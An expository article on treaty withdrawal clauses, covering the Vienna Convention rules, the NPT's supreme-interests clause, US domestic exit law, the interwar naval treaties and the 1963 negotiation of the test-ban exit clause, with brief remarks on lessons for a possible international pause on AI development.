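# Withdrawal clauses and exit from arms control and technology treaties

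## How a state leaves a treaty

A state withdraws from a treaty when it ends its own membership. Modern treaties that limit a weapon or a technology nearly always include terms for withdrawal. Typically the departing state must give some months' notice and keep to the treaty's limits until the notice period ends. Governments have used such terms to leave agreements on warships, missile defences, nuclear weapons, land mines and greenhouse gas emissions. Others have threatened to leave and then stayed, stopped carrying out a treaty without leaving it, or let one expire.

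A government may refuse to join a treaty that it sees no way to leave, but a treaty that parties can leave overnight offers little security to those that disarm. An international pause or cap on artificial intelligence (AI) development would involve the same trade-off. Negotiators would need to consider how fast a party could leave, how fast the others could respond, and how the parties could lift a limit they no longer needed.

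### Withdrawal, suspension, expiry and consent

Many treaties call withdrawal "denunciation", and *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) treats the two words as interchangeable. A treaty with many members normally continues for the rest when one state leaves, but a treaty between two states ends. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit defences against long-range missiles, ended when the United States left it in 2002 (Ahlström, *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*).

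A party can also suspend a treaty, which means it stops performing its obligations while the treaty remains formally in force. Russia did this on 21 February 2023 with New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Neither side withdrew, and New START expired on 5 February 2026, the last day of its extended term, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The parties can also end a treaty by consent, often because they have agreed on a new one. Under Article XIV of the *New START Treaty*, the 2002 American-Russian treaty on strategic offensive reductions terminated on the day New START entered into force.

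These distinctions matter most to a government that might want to return to a treaty. A state that has suspended a treaty is still a party and can resume its obligations. A state that has withdrawn must join again, and no state can rejoin a treaty that has expired.

### The Vienna Convention, step by step

The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in January 1980 and has 119 parties by the United Nations' count. The United States is not a party, but Taheran (2023) notes in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* that it accepts many of the provisions as customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have signed anything. Article 42 allows a state to end or leave a treaty only under the treaty's own terms or the Convention's.

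Under Article 54, a state may ordinarily leave a treaty either as its provisions allow or at any time if all the parties consent. Consent is practical when two governments both want something new, but in a treaty with more than a hundred members a single refusal can block an exit. Leaving therefore depends almost entirely on the terms the negotiators wrote, which they are free to choose. Helfer describes clauses that allow withdrawal at any time, clauses with a lock-in period (an initial stretch of years in which nobody may give notice), and clauses that permit withdrawal only at fixed intervals or after a particular event. NATO's founding treaty combined a lock-in period of twenty years with a notice period of one year. According to Helfer, a state that ignores such conditions is still a party to the treaty and may be in breach of it. Under Article 44, a state must also withdraw from the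 whole treaty rather than parts of it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties evidently intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In those cases, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer cites a 2010 study of a random sample of 142 agreements, in which 60 per cent had an exit clause but more than half of the security agreements did not.

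Those exceptions are vague because members of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafted the Convention, disagreed about which treaties states could leave. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed a presumption against exit, with exceptions for treaties such as alliances and commercial agreements. In a 1963 report, Humphrey Waldock rejected the general presumption and sorted treaties by type instead. Under his proposal, states could leave trade agreements and alliances, but disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The drafters could not agree on his categories and left them out. Still, his treatment of disarmament treaties suggests that a government would have a weak case for leaving an arms control treaty that had no exit clause.

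In 1997, North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The United Nations Human Rights Committee replied that the omission was deliberate, because other human rights agreements of the same period had such a clause, and that the rights belonged to the people living in the country. The Secretary-General also concluded that North Korea could not leave on its own, because Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties required every other party's consent. Denmark wrote that it did not consent. North Korea appears to have given way, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report under the treaty.

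A state may also cite another party's material breach as grounds for leaving. Article 60 defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured state may then terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. *Reheating the Cold War* (2019), a law journal article on the American exit from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, notes that this rule is widely considered customary law.

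The injured states have less freedom in a treaty with many parties. They may terminate it only by unanimous agreement, either for all parties or just between themselves and the violator. A state acting alone may only suspend the treaty. It may do so towards the violator if the breach specially affects it, or towards all parties if the treaty is one where a breach "radically changes the position of every party". A weapons ban fits that description well, because a state that has given up a weapon depends on its rivals having done the same.

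If no party has breached a treaty, Article 57 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows suspension only if the treaty provides for it or all parties consent. This makes suspension as hard as leaving a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. New START had a withdrawal clause but no clause allowing one party to suspend it, so Russia needed some other justification when it suspended the treaty in 2023. *Treaties in Limbo*, in the Fordham International Law Journal, treats Russia's suspension as a test of the law on suspending treaties. While a treaty is lawfully suspended, Article 72 requires the parties to avoid acts that would obstruct its return to normal operation.

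Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

Hungary invoked the rule before the International Court of Justice in a dispute over a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on a joint river project. The treaty had no exit clause. Hungary argued that the project was no longer economically or politically viable and would do irreparable environmental damage. In 1997 the court ruled against it. Taheran summarises the judgment as finding that developments in environmental law were not completely unforeseen and that the change did not radically transform Hungary's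 obligations.

A government that can use an exit clause has little need for the doctrine of changed circumstances. *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (American Society of International Law, 2001) interpreted a statement by President George W. Bush as preparation for invoking changed circumstances against the ABM Treaty, but Bush used the treaty's own exit clause instead. Using an exit clause avoids both a higher legal standard and a slower procedure. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that relies on breach or changed circumstances must notify the other parties of its reasons and wait, normally for at least three months. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side can start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding recommendation.

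Whichever route a state takes, Article 68 allows it to revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect, so the parties can also use the notice period to bargain.

Under Article 70, a state's duty to perform the treaty ends when its withdrawal takes effect, but rights and obligations that arose before then survive. Helfer explains that the state must therefore comply in full during the notice period and remains answerable afterwards for any earlier violation. Article 43 also preserves any duty the state has under other international law.

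Negotiators can add a survival clause, which keeps some obligations in force for years after a state leaves. Many investment treaties use one to protect existing investments for another ten, fifteen or twenty years. Article 70 has no rule about returning equipment or knowledge that a state gained as a member, which is a serious gap when the treaty has helped its members acquire nuclear technology.

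### The supreme-interests clause

Most modern arms control treaties use nearly the same exit clause, which American, British and Soviet negotiators worked out for the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. The best-known version is Article X of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states renounce nuclear weapons. Article X allows a party to withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter ..." (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

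The clause leaves the decision to the departing state and gives no vote to the other parties, a court or an inspectorate. The state must, however, give a statement of the events it believes have jeopardized its supreme interests. This requirement is unusual. Helfer found that most exit clauses in other fields require no justification, and that a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives little more than the date of departure.

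Under the NPT, a withdrawing state sends the statement to all the other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months in advance. Under a two-party agreement such as the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), it sends the statement only to the other side. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), a 1996 ban on all nuclear explosions, has the longest list of recipients. According to an analysis posted by the Federation of American Scientists, they are the other parties, the treaty's Executive Council, the Security Council and the depositary, which is the office that keeps the treaty's official papers.

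The length of notice varies more than the wording does.

| Treaty | Members | Exit clause | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Many states | Article X | Three months |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Article XV | Six months |
| INF Treaty (1987) | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Article XV | Six months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Many states | Article XVI | 90 days |
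| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | Many states | Article IX | Six months |
| New START (2010) | United States and Russia | Article XIV | Three months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Many states | Article 17 | Twelve months |

The INF notice period in the table matches the actual dates. Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 and that the treaty lapsed six months later, on 2 August. The longest notice period in the table, twelve months, is in a treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined. Under that treaty, a party in an armed conflict when the twelve months end remains bound until it is no longer in one. The Geneva Conventions contain a similar rule.

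These clauses take effect only once their treaties are in force. Koplow explains in *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law* that Russia's parliament was not using the CTBT's exit clause when it acted to reverse the country's ratification, because the treaty had not entered into force.

### Can anyone question the reasons?

At the United States Senate's 1963 hearings on the partial test ban, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that the United States would "answer to no tribunal" in deciding whether to leave. Schwelb (1964), in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law*, quotes the remark and accepts it with respect to the exit clause. The clause is a matter of "auto-interpretation", a term the jurist Leo Gross had coined ten years earlier, meaning that each state interprets the words for itself.

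Schwelb nevertheless thought that a state must decide in good faith, because the parties could not have meant to abandon *pacta sunt servanda*, the principle that states must keep their agreements. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, builds on this. It concedes that there may be some danger to future arms control, but argues that the clause must have boundaries that fit general international law.

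Joyner (2012) argues in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that good faith rules out little, since he takes it to mean only sincerity and the absence of pretext. The phrases "it decides" and "it regards" leave every judgement to the departing state, so others may criticise its reasons but cannot overrule them. State practice supports this reading. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, Bush spoke of a changed world rather than of any particular extraordinary event, and no government disputed the validity of the exit. In 2007 the United States told the other NPT parties that the treaty gave them no power to stop a withdrawal, even if they judged the reasons "frivolous or improper".

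Two people who helped to negotiate the NPT, the American George Bunn and the Russian Roland Timerbaev, disagree. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, call the right to leave a qualified one. The 1963 test ban required neither a statement of reasons nor notice to the Security Council. The NPT's negotiators added both, and Bunn and Timerbaev infer that the Council and the other parties were meant to judge whether the reasons were good enough. They also cite Egypt, which said during the negotiations that withdrawal should not be a matter of absolute discretion. (Joyner reads the same history the other way, relying on Mohamed Shaker's study of the negotiations.)

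Joyner has the stronger argument on the narrow question, because a duty to send reasons to the Security Council does not give the Council power to reject them. The power that Bunn and Timerbaev describe comes from the United Nations Charter, which allows the Council to act if a withdrawal threatens international peace, whatever the reasons for it. Acting requires nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The good-faith limit is therefore a real rule, but no particular body is responsible for enforcing it. Ahlström examined the ABM withdrawal and North Korea's 2003 departure from the NPT, and found none of the stated reasons persuasive. He concluded that the duty to explain had not moderated either government, and that neither had suffered negative consequences for leaving.

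Lawyers also disagree about whether a defective notice invalidates a withdrawal. Joyner follows the Japanese scholar Masahiko Asada, who holds that the notice requirements are duties, not conditions for a valid withdrawal. On this view, a state that fails to inform some of the parties, or gives an incomplete statement, breaches its duty and may in theory owe reparation, but its withdrawal is still valid. Asada compares these requirements with the duty to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States usually ignore that duty, but an unreported act can still count as self-defence.

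This is hard to reconcile with Helfer's general rule that an exit in breach of the treaty's conditions has no effect. Taken to its limit, it would also make notice periods worthless, but Asada does not go that far. Although North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving almost at once, he dates its departure to 10 April, after a full three months' notice.

### Who decides at home

International law determines when a state's obligations end, but *Treaty Exit*, a supplement to a law textbook, notes that the law does not address how the state decides to leave. The other parties look at who signed the notice. Under Article 67 of the Vienna Convention, a notice from a head of state, head of government or foreign minister needs no further proof of authority. A state can sometimes contest its own consent to join a treaty if that consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule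 (Article 46), but the Convention has no matching provision for a notice of withdrawal.

In the United States, joining a treaty is much harder than leaving one. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present before the president can ratify a treaty. For New START, the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) records more than 20 hearings and a vote of 71 to 26, six votes above the minimum. The Constitution does not address withdrawal, and Hessel notes in *Founding-Era Jus Ad Bellum and Domestic Treaty Withdrawal* that the Supreme Court has not settled the matter. Early presidents usually sought or received the approval of Congress, but Taheran describes a gradual shift to the modern practice, in which the president acts alone. By her count, the first Trump administration left at least 12 major international agreements, five of which were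 treaties that had gone through the Senate.

The Supreme Court has had one case on the question, *Goldwater v. Carter*. President Jimmy Carter had given notice ending a mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In December 1979 the court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on the reasons. Four justices considered the dispute a political question for the elected branches to settle. Justice Lewis Powell thought the suit premature because Congress as a body had not confronted the president, and added that different treaties might call for different termination procedures. Carter's termination stood, but the court did not decide whether he had the constitutional power to end the treaty alone.

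*Kucinich v. Bush* ended similarly. Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other House members sued over the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and a federal district court dismissed the case in December 2002. It held that the members had no standing because they had suffered no personal injury, and that the case in any event raised a political question. It did not rule on whether the president needed Congress's approval to withdraw.

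Congress had not prohibited withdrawal outright in either case. Taheran argues that such a prohibition would change the analysis, citing Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. She thinks the Supreme Court should hear a case involving such a prohibition and find that the president's power over exit is not exclusive. The legal scholar Harold Koh has proposed a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement would take as much legislative approval as entering it.

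Presidents have resisted congressional limits on withdrawal. In 2019 Congress barred the use of funds for leaving NATO and required advance notice of any exit from the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights. President Donald Trump responded with a signing statement that invoked exclusive constitutional authority. Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, which forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The prohibition does not apply to arms control treaties.

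## The naval treaties, the nuclear test pause and the origin of the modern exit clause

The supreme-interests clause dates from talks in Moscow in July 1963. Governments had already tried two different arrangements. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers bound themselves until the end of 1936 and had to give two years' notice of leaving. The pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 had no treaty or notice period, and ended in 1961, two days after the Soviet Union announced that it would test again.

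### Five navies and a two-year warning

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they could barely afford. They signed the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922) with France and Italy on 6 February 1922, partly "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament", in the words of the preamble. The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which put the three largest navies in a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre above 16 inches. The treaty also set separate caps for aircraft carriers, and the parties agreed to build almost no capital ships for ten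 years.

The treaty also named the capital ships that each navy could keep (FCDO, 1924). The three largest navies had to dispose of the rest, including those still under construction. The United States could finish two more ships of the *West Virginia* class, but then had to give up the *North Dakota* and the *Delaware*. A government that later left the treaty would not get its old ships back and would need years to build new ones.

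Under Article XXIII, the treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936, and a party that wanted to end it on that date had to give notice two years before. If none did, the treaty would continue until two years after a party gave notice. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all five powers, since a navy could hardly keep to its ratio once a rival had abandoned its own.

Article XXII gave parties a faster way out in wartime. A party at war could suspend most of its obligations by notifying the others if the war, "in its opinion", affected its naval defence. The treaty also required the parties to hold a conference after eight years to consider whether new developments in science and engineering required amendments.

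Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower ratio, and by 1934 they had won the argument in Tokyo. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to leave on the earliest date allowed. Time magazine reported that the whole world had long expected the move. The night before Japan gave notice, the admiral commanding the United States Fleet had announced grand manoeuvres.

A second naval treaty, signed in London in 1930, was due to expire on the same day as the Washington treaty. According to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the London treaty extended the halt on replacing capital ships to the end of 1936 and limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies. Only its rules on submarine warfare had no end date. It required the parties to meet in 1935, the first year of Japan's notice period, to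 negotiate a successor.

The conference opened in London in December 1935. Japan asked for a common upper limit on the total size of every navy. The United States and Britain refused, and Japan walked out on 15 January 1936. In March the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty with no caps on total tonnage. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the gun limit to 14 inches, but the gun limit would return to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. The parties could also exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built larger ships.

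### What the two years were worth

The table gives the first of each navy's new battleships from these years, and the first American ship designed to a higher limit.

| Battleship | Navy | Keel laid | Tons as designed | Main guns | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Littorio* | Italy | October 1934 | 35,000 declared, about 40,000 in fact | 15-inch | 1940 |
| *Richelieu* | France | October 1935 | 35,000 | 15-inch | 1940 |
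| *King George V* | Britain | 1 January 1937 | 35,000 | 14-inch | December 1940 |
| *North Carolina* | United States | 27 October 1937 | 35,000 | 16-inch | April 1941 |
| *Yamato* | Japan | 4 November 1937 | About 64,000 | 18.1-inch | December 1941 |
| *Iowa* | United States | June 1940 | 45,000 | 16-inch | February 1943 |

(France and Italy could start before 1937 because they had unused allowances from the 1920s, although the *Richelieu* took France over its allowance and the *Littorio* was far too heavy.)

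Britain used the warning to order two battleships in July 1936, and laid down both on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits lapsed. The United States laid down the *North Carolina* eight days before Japan began the *Yamato*. Japan's exit therefore gave it no period in which it could build and the others could not. By the time the *Yamato* entered service, Britain and the United States had commissioned five new battleships between them.

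The notice period also delayed Japan very little. The Japanese naval staff had asked for designs for the *Yamato* class in October 1934, two months before the government gave notice, and the designers took until early 1937 to settle on one, so Japan could not have started the ship much sooner even if the treaty had allowed it to leave at once. A notice period only delays a state if it is longer than the state's resumption time, which is the time the state needs to begin the restricted activity after deciding to leave.

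The other navies knew when the limits would end but not what Japan would build, so a right to inspect Japanese shipyards would have helped them more than a third year of warning. Japan kept the size of the *Yamato* secret, and for most of the war American intelligence believed the ship had 16-inch guns. American and British designers had been working with 14-inch guns in the hope that Japan would accept the new limit. When the April 1937 deadline passed, the United States changed the *North Carolina* to 16-inch guns. Britain kept the smaller guns because a change would have delayed ships it wanted quickly. Early in 1938 Japan declined to tell the three treaty powers whether it was exceeding 35,000 tons, and they invoked their right to build larger ships. In June the United States and Britain settled on 45,000 tons. The first American ship of that size was the *Iowa*, laid down five and a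 half years after Japan gave notice.

Japan had also prepared to exceed the limits while staying within them. It armed the *Mogami* class of cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, as the 1930 treaty required, but designed the ships to take 8-inch guns, which it fitted in 1939 and 1940. It also built submarine tenders that could be converted into aircraft carriers. The treaties limited finished ships but largely did not restrict such preparations.

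Other navies had reasons besides Japan's notice for some of what they did after 1934. The United States had never built up to its treaty limits, and Congress authorised the navy to do so in March 1934, nine months before Japan acted. A lack of money had held back American shipbuilding as much as the treaty had. Still, without the two years' warning, Britain would probably not have had its designs ready and its orders placed by New Year's Day 1937.

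### A pause without a treaty

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests had made a halt to testing popular in much of the world, but the American government was divided over the idea. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Atomic Energy Commission chairman Lewis Strauss and senior Pentagon officials thought the United States needed tests to keep its lead over the Soviet Union. President Dwight D. Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw that a pause would improve the country's image.

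The pause came about through separate declarations. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, just after finishing a series. In August Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, and Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn because the other two had not stopped. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union set off two more explosions in the first days of November, and then none of the three powers tested for 34 months.

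No government had promised a notice period, and the promises governments did make became weaker. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did so first. Eisenhower extended the American pause only to the end of that year. On 29 December 1959 he said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce its intention beforehand. He did not say how much notice it would give.

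France had never joined the pause, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in February 1960. The Soviet Union cited the French tests and the Berlin crisis when it announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, which it did on 1 September. By early November it had set off nearly 60 nuclear explosions, including the largest ever, of about 50 megatons, on 30 October.

A series of that size takes months to prepare, and the Soviet Union had been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled a meeting on 10 July 1961 at which Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told weapons scientists that they would test again in the autumn. Sakharov objected in a note, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The scientists therefore had at least seven weeks' notice of the resumption, compared with two days for other governments.

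On 5 September, President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume. The first, a small one, took place in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. The United States did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union, when it began a long series in the Pacific.

Part of that delay was deliberate. Kennedy said in March 1962 that his government had been "determined not to rush into imitating" the Soviet tests. But the American test organisation was also not ready. The military had to set up a new task force for the Pacific series, and the United States had to get Britain's agreement to use Christmas Island. The weapons laboratories had kept up their theoretical work during the pause, and Los Alamos had run experiments with explosive yields of less than a pound of TNT. But the laboratories had not kept the people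 and equipment for a large atmospheric series on standby.

In the same speech, Kennedy said that his government had looked into doing so and found it impossible. He argued that leading scientists in a free society would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and that large laboratories could not stay alert while waiting for another country to break an agreement. He concluded that the United States should never again accept a pause without inspections.

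Inspections would not have solved this problem. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962) shows both sides arguing about the testing pause the year after it ended. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, complained that the Soviet Union had broken "its solemn word" and that the world had hardly condemned it. Vasily Kuznetsov, for the Soviet Union, replied that from late 1958 to September 1961 neither side had said it suspected the other of secret tests, although each had only its own detection stations. Because the Soviet Union ended the pause with a public announcement, inspectors looking for secret explosions would have had nothing to report unless they also had a right to look for preparations.

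Neither government wanted that right to exist. At the same meeting Dean said that the proposed test ban would leave states free to do laboratory work and other preparation for testing. Until disarmament had progressed further, he said, a country had to stay ready to test because others might be preparing in secret. That was a reasonable lesson from 1961, but staying ready also meant that any party could leave the ban quickly.

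### The first drafts of an exit clause

Dean was presenting two American and British draft treaties, one banning all nuclear tests and the other banning them everywhere except underground. Both had exit clauses that listed the permitted grounds. Under the complete ban, a party could leave if others had not fulfilled their obligations, or if its national security was in jeopardy for one of three reasons: a failure of the inspection arrangements, a nuclear explosion by a state outside the treaty, or an explosion that nobody could attribute. The partial ban had a similar list but left out inspections.

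A party could not leave at once even if it had grounds. It first had to ask for a conference of the parties and explain its reasons. It could give notice up to 60 days later, and under the complete ban another 60 days had to pass before it was out. Dean said that the procedure would make any attempt to leave "a most serious act". (Bunn and Timerbaev, writing four decades later, gave the notice period in the partial draft as three months. Dean mentioned only periods of 60 days.)

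The two sides never agreed on how many inspections a complete ban would need. In July 1963 Kennedy sent the diplomat W. Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Lord Hailsham represented Britain, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko led the Soviet delegation.

Gromyko wanted no exit clause. He didn't deny that a state might have to leave, but asked why the treaty should "relish this possibility", as Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*. He thought a clause would make the treaty look weaker to the public. Hailsham agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. As a lawyer, though, he preferred to write down the circumstances for withdrawal, and he warned that a party might leave suddenly if the treaty didn't require notice.

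Each side already had a particular country in mind. The Soviet Union said it would have to reconsider its position if France stayed out of the treaty and kept testing. The United States was worried about China, which had not yet tested a weapon. Harriman told Gromyko that the US government would feel differently about the clause if the Soviet Union could assure it that China would join within a reasonable time, but Gromyko could not.

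The American case also depended on the Senate, where the treaty needed a two-thirds majority. Gromyko asked whether senators might object if the treaty had no exit clause. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, Harriman called that an understatement and said that approval "might be impossible". The Senate might also attach its own reservations, which the Soviet Union could like even less than the clause.

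Harriman tried a new draft, and offered to call it a "duration clause" because the word "withdrawal" seemed to bother the Soviet side. Harriman and Fisher's *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18* gives the text. The draft began by saying that the parties expected the treaty to last indefinitely. A party could reconsider if another party broke the treaty, or if any other state did something the treaty forbade. It would have to consult the others and give at least 60 days' notice. The notice would count only if given between 60 and 120 days after the event, so that no party could leave over an explosion from years before.

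Gromyko replied that the substance had not changed, but he was interested in a trade. He wanted to remove an article in the American and British draft that would have allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, with the consent of all the original parties. By the end of 17 July, Harriman thought that the Soviet Union would accept an exit clause if the United States dropped that article (*Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*).

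### How the wording was settled

Gromyko read out a Soviet clause the next day. It based the right to withdraw on national sovereignty and let a party withdraw, with advance notice, if it decided that "extraordinary circumstances" had jeopardised its supreme interests. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*, he said that omitting any mention of "violators" helped because the clause then cast no doubt on anyone's intentions.

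At a White House meeting that day, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, Under Secretary of State George Ball doubted that the Senate would accept the draft, because it let a party leave for reasons unrelated to testing. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had justified its resumption of tests in 1961 in much the same terms. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the Russians wanted an agreement and would give way if the Americans waited.

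Harriman went back on 19 July with instructions to replace "extraordinary circumstances" with a reference to a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments. He hinted that the talks could break down over the point. Gromyko objected that this was the old formula again, accusing someone of a violation. Hailsham asked whether any wording that mentioned a nuclear event would be unacceptable, even if it did not imply a violation. "Yes, indeed!" Gromyko answered, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*. He preferred broader language that would cover explosions without naming them, and said everyone would understand the reference.

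Bunn and Timerbaev explain that Gromyko was so firm because he was trying to avoid any wording that China might read as a reference to its own future tests. The Soviet Union and China were still formally allies, though they were quarrelling in public. So the clause is vague mainly because of a diplomatic difficulty in one month of 1963, and its drafters did not set out to give states a wide choice of reasons for leaving.

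The U.S. State Department told Harriman to hold out. Its *Telegram From the Department of State* called the Soviet version "totally illusory" because a party could cancel the treaty on 90 days' notice for any reason. It also suggested he argue that a state always has the *power* to abandon a treaty when its supreme interests are at stake, but has a *right* to withdraw only if another party has broken the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal. On this view, an exit clause makes a treaty more dignified, since a state that has to leave can do so without breaking its word.

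Gromyko made the decisive concession on 20 July, when he said he would limit the clause to events "related to the contents of the treaty" to rule out any misunderstanding. Hailsham thought this a substantial improvement, as the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20* records, and Harriman referred it to Washington. Two days later Harriman proposed to settle the remaining differences through translation. In the English text, "subject matter" would replace "contents" and "extraordinary events" would replace "extraordinary circumstances", while the Russian text would stay unchanged. Gromyko agreed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*.

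The Americans got a withdrawal clause that they could defend in the Senate, and the Soviet Union avoided any mention of explosions or violators. The final text of the test ban dropped the conference of the parties, the list of grounds for withdrawal and the time limit on old events. A departing state only had to notify the others, whereas under the 1962 drafts it would have had to explain itself to them in person.

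The length of notice received far less attention than the grounds for withdrawal. On 19 July, Harriman offered to make the notice period longer or shorter, as the Soviet Union preferred. (His telegram gives the period as nine months, but Washington's reply gives it as 90 days.) At a meeting on 21 July, John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, supported the clause and wanted a short notice period of 60 to 90 days. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) reports his view without explaining it. A government worried about Chinese tests had an obvious interest in being able to leave quickly. None of these records shows anyone working out how long the other parties would need to respond to a departure, although the United States had needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests a year before.

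The final text, printed in Hansard (1963) on 25 July, gives the treaty unlimited duration and requires three months' notice of withdrawal. In Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Treaty*, a member of Parliament asked what the negotiators had agreed about the nature of the "extraordinary events" that would permit withdrawal. The minister Edward Heath replied that the interpretation "must be a matter for the parties concerned".

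### What happened when the feared events came

The Senate approved the treaty in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Kennedy administration had promised four safeguards: it would keep testing underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations. In effect, it promised the readiness that Kennedy had called impossible eighteen months earlier. It could do so because the treaty still allowed underground tests, which gave the laboratories real work and kept their staff together. A complete halt would have made that readiness hard to maintain, as the test pause that ended in 1961 had done.

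China tested its first nuclear weapon in the atmosphere in October 1964, the event for which American negotiators had wanted the clause. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974, and neither country had joined the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both stayed in, and no party has withdrawn. The clause mattered mainly for getting the treaty through the Senate. Both governments could still do most of the testing their militaries needed underground, so they had little to gain by leaving.

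### Two additions for the Non-Proliferation Treaty

When American and Soviet diplomats drafted the NPT, they reused the 1963 clause and added duties to notify the Security Council and give reasons. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, found no similar duty to give reasons in other arms control treaties of the time.

Other governments questioned both additions. Brazil argued that the Security Council's role was to keep the peace and that it should have no part in withdrawal from a treaty, especially since some Council members might not be parties. An American delegate answered that the Council ought to discuss any situation that could affect international peace. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, the Soviet delegate added that the withdrawing state should itself explain its reasons to the Council and the other parties. Romania proposed deleting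 the requirement for a statement of events, arguing that the withdrawing government should decide what to include in its notice.

Several states without nuclear weapons proposed wider grounds for leaving, but the two superpowers accepted none of their proposals. Nielsen and Simpson, drawing on Mohamed Shaker's history of the treaty, describe a Brazilian proposal to cover circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" a country's supreme interests. Nigeria wanted a right to leave if others were frustrating the treaty's aims, or if a state's refusal to join upset the balance of power in its region. Canada objected that such a clause could delay ratification, because governments would wait to see who else joined. Burma suggested that states should also have grounds to leave if the nuclear powers failed to pursue disarmament in good faith.

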